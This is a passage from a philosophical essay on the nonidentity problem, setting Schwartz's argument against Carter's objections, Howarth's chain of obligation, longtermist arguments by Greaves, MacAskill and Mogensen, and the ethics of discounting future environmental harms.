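Clara can harm Xerksis only if Xerksis will exist whether or not she stops polluting. Carter considers it absurd that every one of a person's damaging acts could determine whether each future person exists. Yet he had written, when explaining Schwartz's argument, that "even the slightest change now will result in a greatly different future".

Greaves gives an example of such a change in *Cluelessness*. If you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road, you both then delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, which will probably change the identity of any child they conceive that day. The number of people whose identities you have affected then grows with each generation.

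In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it affects 700,000 person-days in any way. This looks cautious, because they assume one child per person, and if a life lasts about 27,000 days, 700,000 person-days should include about 26 conceptions. They accept that not every drive to the supermarket changes who is born, though each carries a significant risk of doing so.

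Suppose that one altered conception produces a new child, and that the child and each descendant have two children. The thirty-third generation will then number more than eight billion. At twenty-five to thirty years per generation, the altered conception would take roughly 800 to 1,000 years to affect everyone. Marriages between descendants would slow this down, but descendants would also speed it up by delaying and distracting everyone around them. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that it would take "hundreds or thousands of years" before everyone affected by an act also owed their existence to it. *Infinite utility* (2021) treats it as plausible that any two futures eventually have no individuals in common.

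If these estimates are roughly right, the harmed individuals Carter describes exist only for a limited time after the act. Schwartz thought that a policy would lead to an entirely different population in about six generations, while one of Clara's car journeys might take several times as long to do so. During the centuries after the policy's effect is complete but before the journey's is, her journey could harm people whom the lack of a policy does not harm. But the waste in Carter's own example remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. A truck going to site A holds up different drivers from a truck going to site B. Ten thousand years later, it is extremely unlikely that the same person would be alive to walk past site A in both cases.

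Carter's fallback argument is that we cannot tell whose existence depends on a given act, so the act still risks harming someone. On the comparative account, though, an act can harm only people who would have existed without it. The risk of harm therefore approaches zero as the chance that there are any such people approaches zero.

Carter also offers an argument that does rely on intuition. In one future, Andrea pollutes so heavily that Xerksis, Yolanda and Zak spend their lives in considerable pain, barely glad to have been born, but they would not have existed otherwise. In another, she pollutes less, and three different people, who would have existed anyway, suffer slightly. She harms nobody in the first future and three people in the second. Carter infers that Schwartz must rank the second future as worse, and he calls that ranking absurd. Schwartz did not propose a ranking of futures,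 but he would have to say that Andrea owes it to someone to avoid the mild suffering and owes it to nobody to avoid the severe suffering.

### Wronging people without making them worse off

In his reply to Partridge, Carter also attacks the comparative account of harm. In his example, two assassins shoot the President at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed her instantly. Surely each assassin harms her, yet neither makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been, because the other would have killed her anyway. Carter concludes that making people worse off is one way of harming them and that there must be others, so we cannot be certain that pollution does not harm remote people.

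The case of the two assassins does show that the comparative account needs amending. Since the President would have lived if neither assassin had fired, the obvious amendment is that people harm someone when they belong to a group whose acts together make that person worse off. Both assassins then count as harming the President, but we still do not count as harming Dora, because she would not have existed if all of us had behaved better. Her case requires a more radical change, to an account on which making people ill harms them whatever would have happened otherwise. Many philosophers do reject the comparative account, as MacAskill and Mogensen point out, but the case of the two assassins is no reason to go that far.

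In a note, Carter discusses a more useful example from James Woodward, in which an airline refuses to sell a Black man a ticket for a flight that later ends in disaster. Carter suggests that the airline wrongs the man rather than harming him. If an airline can wrong a man while saving his life, perhaps we can wrong Dora without making her worse off. That would be a problem for Schwartz, because he asked whether rejecting P would wrong anyone "in some broad sense", but his premises cover only harms and lost benefits.

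We would have to say which of her rights we violate. Elliot (1989), in *The Rights of Future People*, argued against Schwartz that we should try to prevent violations of rights, whoever holds them. On this view, we should prefer a policy that leads to clean air over one that leads to a polluted atmosphere and a population whose rights go unmet. Carter objects that if the right in question is a right not to be harmed, Schwartz's problem returns, because the pollution makes none of these people worse off.

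This objection does not apply to a right to breathable air, because we can violate that right whether or not the person would otherwise have existed. Schwartz might answer that nobody has a right to something they could never have had. Elliot rejects a similar restriction, that future people have rights only to what is available when they come into existence. But Elliot still has to answer Parfit's point that people who are glad to be alive might waive the right.

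### Howarth's chain of obligation

Partridge suggests that we also consider the generations in between, who would live through the decline of their civilisation. He compares a civilisation to a rope that holds together although no single strand runs its whole length. In *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, Howarth (1992) develops a similar idea into a precise argument that begins with children who are already alive.

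The argument relies mainly on two principles. The first is that contemporaries who would benefit equally from resources should have equal shares, and the second is that it is wrong to put people in a position where they cannot meet their obligations to others. Howarth applies these to a society that lives on corn. Adults eat some of the stock and plant the rest, which grows at a rate *n* for the next generation. If *S* is the stock and *c* is what the adults eat, the next generation inherits (1 + *n*)(*S* − *c*). The largest amount that every generation can eat is *nS*/(1 + *n*).

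As an invented example, suppose the stock is 100 units, it grows by 25% per generation, and bare subsistence takes 5 units. Every generation can eat 20 units. But if the present adults care only about equality with their own children and about keeping later lives worth living, they can eat 46.7 units and leave enough for their children to eat the same amount and for each later generation to eat 5.

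But the children will have children of their own. They will inherit 66.7 units, and if they treat their own children as equals, and those children do the same, each generation can eat only 13.3. So the present adults have forced their children either to eat less than the 20 units they could have had or to fail the next generation. The same reasoning applies if the shortage is many generations away. The last generation to live well would owe its children an equal share and would have to cut back, so the generation before should have left it more, and so on back to the present.

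Howarth's argument largely holds even if we accept Schwartz's premises. Howarth assumes that each generation's children are born before it decides how much to consume, so overconsumption makes existing children worse off. Real societies make such decisions over decades, before many of the affected children are conceived, but some children are always already alive. We can owe it to those children to conserve, even if we owe nothing to their remote descendants. Schwartz's formal conclusion stands, but his opening thesis does not, because a duty to living children can require us to provide benefits that last indefinitely.

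How much it requires depends on what parents owe their children. If each generation had to leave the next only 90% of its own standard of living, the tenth generation after ours could live at 35% of our standard without anyone failing in a duty. Howarth avoids this decline by requiring equality, or at least that consumption never fall from one generation to the next.

The chain also depends on each generation's having some control over what it passes on, as it does with corn, soil or fuel. Suppose we bury waste that nobody can recover and that will leak in three hundred years. Our children and every later generation until the leak can treat their own children as equals. The people alive when it leaks will be unable to protect their children, but they would not have existed if we had stored the waste safely. If later generations can prevent the leak by guarding or repairing the site, the chain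 applies again, because we have left our children a burden that they must either bear or pass on.

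## What the argument means for longtermist ethics

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important feature of our most important choices. Schwartz's thesis is hard to reconcile with either. If a policy adopted today leads, within six generations, to an entirely different population than would otherwise have existed, then on his premises we owe no lasting benefits to anyone born after about 2200.

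In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill defend a claim about value and a claim about obligation. The first is that in a wide range of decisions, the best option, given what we know, is among the few with the best expected effects on the very long-run future, meaning everything more than 100, or even 1,000, years from now. The second is that we ought to choose one of those few. Their case depends on how many people may live then. A 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years, with ten billion people per century, makes the expected number of future people a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

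In *What We Owe the Future*, a book for general readers, MacAskill (2022) uses a nonidentity case to argue that creating a happy person is not morally neutral. Suppose a couple can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or wait and have a different child who will not. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one is as good as having the other, but waiting is clearly better.

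Judging by their citations, longtermists took the nonidentity problem from Parfit. The 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper cites Parfit but not Schwartz. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) credits the point about changing identities to Parfit, with Leibniz as a forerunner. Schwartz argued against something very like longtermism decades before it had a name, but nothing in either paper suggests it was a response to him.

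### Preventing extinction and improving the future

Longtermists want to prevent human extinction so that later generations exist. They also want to make life better for them if they do exist.

If a virus killed everyone next year, it would deprive eight billion people of the rest of their lives, and on Schwartz's premises we could owe it to them to prevent that. But the people who would have lived in later centuries would never exist, so we could not owe it to them. Leaving them out greatly reduces how much prevention is worth. Thornley, in *Summary*, reports an estimate from the 2021 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut the risk of extinction this century by about 1 in 2.2 million. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, that is about 200 million extra lives for every $100, while the best near-term charities save a life for about $4,000.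 If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same reduction in risk saves about 3,600 lives, at about $69 million each. As protection against extinction, the spending is then thousands of times less cost-effective than the best charities, rather than billions of times more. This calculation leaves out the deaths that better healthcare would prevent in lesser pandemics.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that on a person-affecting view extinction may be, in itself, "at worst neutral". They reply that longtermists can still try to raise the average well-being of whoever lives later. In one example, a world government has a 1% chance of emerging this century. Grants of $1 billion would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. With the benefit spread over a quadrillion people, a $10,000 donation would do as much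 good as saving 100 lives, while the same money spent on malaria prevention would save about three.

They say any plausible theory must agree that this goal is valuable. But Schwartz's argument applies to it directly, because better institutions will lead to different people being born. On his premises, almost none of the good equivalent to those 100 lives benefits anyone.

Schwartz's exception for lives not worth living may give us a duty to avoid policies that would lead to vast numbers of such lives, however far in the future. Thornley mentions this aim when discussing artificial superintelligence, which might shape the future for a very long time according to bad values. So Schwartz could agree with longtermists that we should prevent a terrible future while denying that we owe anyone a flourishing one.

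### Two populations of ten billion

Suppose policy A leads to ten billion people at welfare level 80 three centuries from now, and policy B leads to ten billion entirely different people at level 40. Everyone in both futures is glad to be alive.

According to the person-affecting restriction, B is not worse than A, because nobody who lives under B would have been better off under A. If A requires any sacrifice from people now alive, they may choose B. An impersonal principle favours A, which has twice the total well-being and twice the average.

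On a wide person-affecting view, being brought into a good life is a benefit, even though the person would otherwise not have existed to be worse off. McMahan calls this a noncomparative benefit. A gives each of its inhabitants a benefit of 80 and B only 40, so we have reason to choose A for the sake of the people who will live under it. This contradicts Schwartz's premise that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been.

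Greaves and MacAskill use "wide" for a different kind of view, which pairs each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger and compares their welfare. In every pair here, the person under A is better off. The two kinds of wide view agree about this case but not about others. The table shows the results if B instead leads to 25 billion people at level 40, or to extinction. It assumes that we add up the benefits of existence and give no weight to unpaired people.

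| View | 10 billion at 80, or 10 billion at 40 | 10 billion at 80, or 25 billion at 40 | 10 billion at 80, or nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting restriction | Neither is worse | Neither is worse | Neither is worse |
| Impersonal total principle | 80 is better | 40 is better | 80 is better |
| Wide view: existence as a benefit | 80 is better | 40 is better | 80 is better |
| Wide view: pairing | 80 is better | 80 is better | Neither is worse |

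Counting existence as a benefit gives the same verdicts as the total principle, so anyone who adopts it to escape Schwartz's conclusion also faces the Repugnant Conclusion. Pairing avoids that conclusion and supports improving the future, but not preventing extinction. It is hard to see what makes pairing person-affecting, though, because a woman living under B has no connection with her partner in A and could never have had the partner's higher welfare.

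### From a better future to an obligation

Wilkinson argues that it is hard to deny that A is better, even when A requires a sacrifice from people now alive. He reports that two critics of longtermism, Kieran Setiya and Michael Plant, appeal to the idea that neglecting the future is better for some people and worse for nobody. Suppose that ten billion present people live at welfare level 80 and a hundred billion later people at level 40. With a long-range policy, the present people would live at level 70 and a hundred billion different later people at level 80. The policy raises average welfare from about 44 to 79, nearly doubles the total and makes welfare far more equal. Anyone who denies that this is an improvement must hold that something besides the total, the average and equality matters.

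Schwartz would have held that, since he thought it mattered whether anyone was worse off. He could also grant that the policy leads to a better outcome and still deny that we must adopt it, because Wilkinson's argument concerns only which outcomes are better.

Mogensen defends a position of this kind in *Staking Our Future*. In his example, a woman named Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits a year. He assumes that blindness lowers welfare and agrees that waiting would be better. But if she could have only the blind child, she would be free to have that child or none, and if she could have only the sighted child, she would be free to have none. Mogensen does not think this proves that she may have the blind child when she could have the sighted one, but he thinks people who say she must wait owe us an explanation.

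One possible explanation is that if we are going to create someone, and we could create someone better off without any sacrifice, we should do that. Mogensen offers a counterexample to a similar principle. A doctor who can save only one of two patients need not choose the one who would recover without pain. But unlike Hiroko's possible children, who have no claim to exist, both patients already exist and each has a claim to be saved, which may be why the doctor is free to choose.

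To explain how waiting could be better without being obligatory, Mogensen distinguishes what a reason can justify from what it can require. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger at great risk to yourself. You may also play video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the promise in order to play video games. So the reason to save the stranger can justify breaking a promise, yet it does not require you to give up playing video games. Mogensen suggests that the goodness of a future person's life can justify creating that person but can never require it, while the badness of a miserable life can require us not to create it.

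Greaves and MacAskill argue that high enough stakes override personal freedoms, as they did in wartime Britain. This argument would succeed if our reason to prefer better future lives were merely weak. Even if each future person counted for only a thousandth as much as someone now alive, a quadrillion of them would outweigh the present population. But if that reason cannot require anything of us, adding more people won't create an obligation. Mogensen argues that if Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may do so any number of times, so the loss of value can grow without limit and never create an obligation. The step from once to any number of times is doubtful, because many people think you may turn down any particular request from a charity but may not resolve to turn down all of them.

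Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the nonidentity objection proves too much. Any serious climate policy changes who will be born, so the objection would imply that governments are never obliged to take significant action on climate change, which Greaves and MacAskill consider clearly wrong. Their reply overstates Schwartz's commitments, because climate change also harms people now alive and people who will be born soon whatever we do. If we set those people aside, the reply rests only on the judgment that we should not ruin the distant future, which McMahan had already urged against Schwartz.

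In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) looks for an answer that keeps morality concerned with particular individuals. He holds that the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in it only permits us to create it. This could explain why we should avoid policy B if people at level 40 suffer more than people at level 80 would. If they suffer no more but are less happy, it is less clear what would require us to choose A.

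Principle Q, Parfit's rule for same-number choices, doesn't establish longtermism either. As Wilkinson notes, a policy that changes who is born will almost inevitably also change how many are born. Strictly speaking, then, Q applies to hardly any real policy. Greaves and MacAskill's improvements change numbers only slightly, and it would be odd if one extra person among ten billion made two futures impossible to compare. But extending Q to small differences in number still leaves open how to treat large ones, including extinction.

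The dispute continues in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics with chapters on whether additional lives make the world better and whether a world without us would be worse. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, question how much the standard arguments establish even if they succeed. They distinguish the minimal longtermism those arguments support from a more expansive view, and leave open which is more plausible.

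### Consequences nobody can foresee

James Lenman raised a separate worry in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). An act that changes who is born has a vast number of further consequences, and we can foresee hardly any of them. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we seem to have almost no idea which acts are right.

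Greaves's *Cluelessness* offers a partial answer. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her. If we have no reason to think either more likely, the possibilities cancel out in the expected value. Cases are harder when we have specific reasons pointing in different directions. Giving out bed nets saves children from malaria, but it may also affect population size and economic growth for centuries, for better or worse, and we have no reason to assume that these effects balance.

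Thornley says that Greaves and MacAskill consider five versions of this objection, including some based on vague probabilities and on possibilities that nobody has thought of. They conclude that none undermines their case. They point out that near-term charities have unforeseeable effects too, and that someone unsure how to improve the far future can pay for research or save the money for later.

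Schwartz's argument does not depend on this uncertainty. Lenman's worry is a problem for people who reject Schwartz's premises on impersonal grounds, because they need some assurance that a policy will make the distant future better.

### Environmental law and discounting

Crespi, who accepts a conclusion close to Schwartz's, applies it to cost-benefit analysis. Analysts estimate how much the people affected by a policy would pay to obtain its benefits or avoid its harms, compared with what would happen otherwise. Crespi argues that in doing this for future people, they tacitly assume that the same people will exist whatever we decide. For example, if they ask what a woman in 2330 would pay to live without leaking nuclear waste, they assume that she could have existed without the leak.

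Crespi imagines a referendum among the people born because of a policy. Since they would not exist without it, he expects nearly all of them to vote for it, even if its effects were catastrophic. He therefore gives the welfare of remote generations no weight of its own. But if we had chosen the opposite policy, the people born because of that policy would have supported it just as overwhelmingly. The referendum may show that no voter has a complaint, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer either policy.

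In practice, Crespi's proposal may change less than it seems to, because analysts already discount future costs heavily. Suppose ten billion people three hundred years from now would each pay $1,000 to be rid of the waste. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that $10 trillion cost counts today as about $1.4 billion, and Crespi's proposal would reduce that figure to zero.

Duncan Purves has defended discounting itself on similar grounds. According to Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), Purves would discount the costs of policies that change who is born, provided that the policies don't lead to lives not worth living. The later someone lives, the more likely they are to owe their existence to the policy and so have some reason to be glad of it. Time matters here only as a rough guide to how many identities have changed.

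If nonidentity is the justification for discounting future losses, it does not support the constant annual rate that economists commonly use. In the model of population replacement with random mating and 5% of conceptions disturbed, 46% of the fourth generation would have existed anyway, but only 4% of the sixth. Even if we ignored everyone else, we would have to give the fourth generation's losses 46% of their full weight. A rate of 3% a year gives losses 100 to 120 years away only about 3% to 5%.

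Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, thinks changes of identity have a more limited effect, weakening the objection that we are inflicting harm but leaving other reasons to care how well people live. Parfit had argued that we must not discount grave harms merely because the victims are distant relations. Mogensen answers that, on the comparative account of harm, climate policy may not harm remote people at all. But he calls it absurd to infer that their welfare doesn't matter morally.
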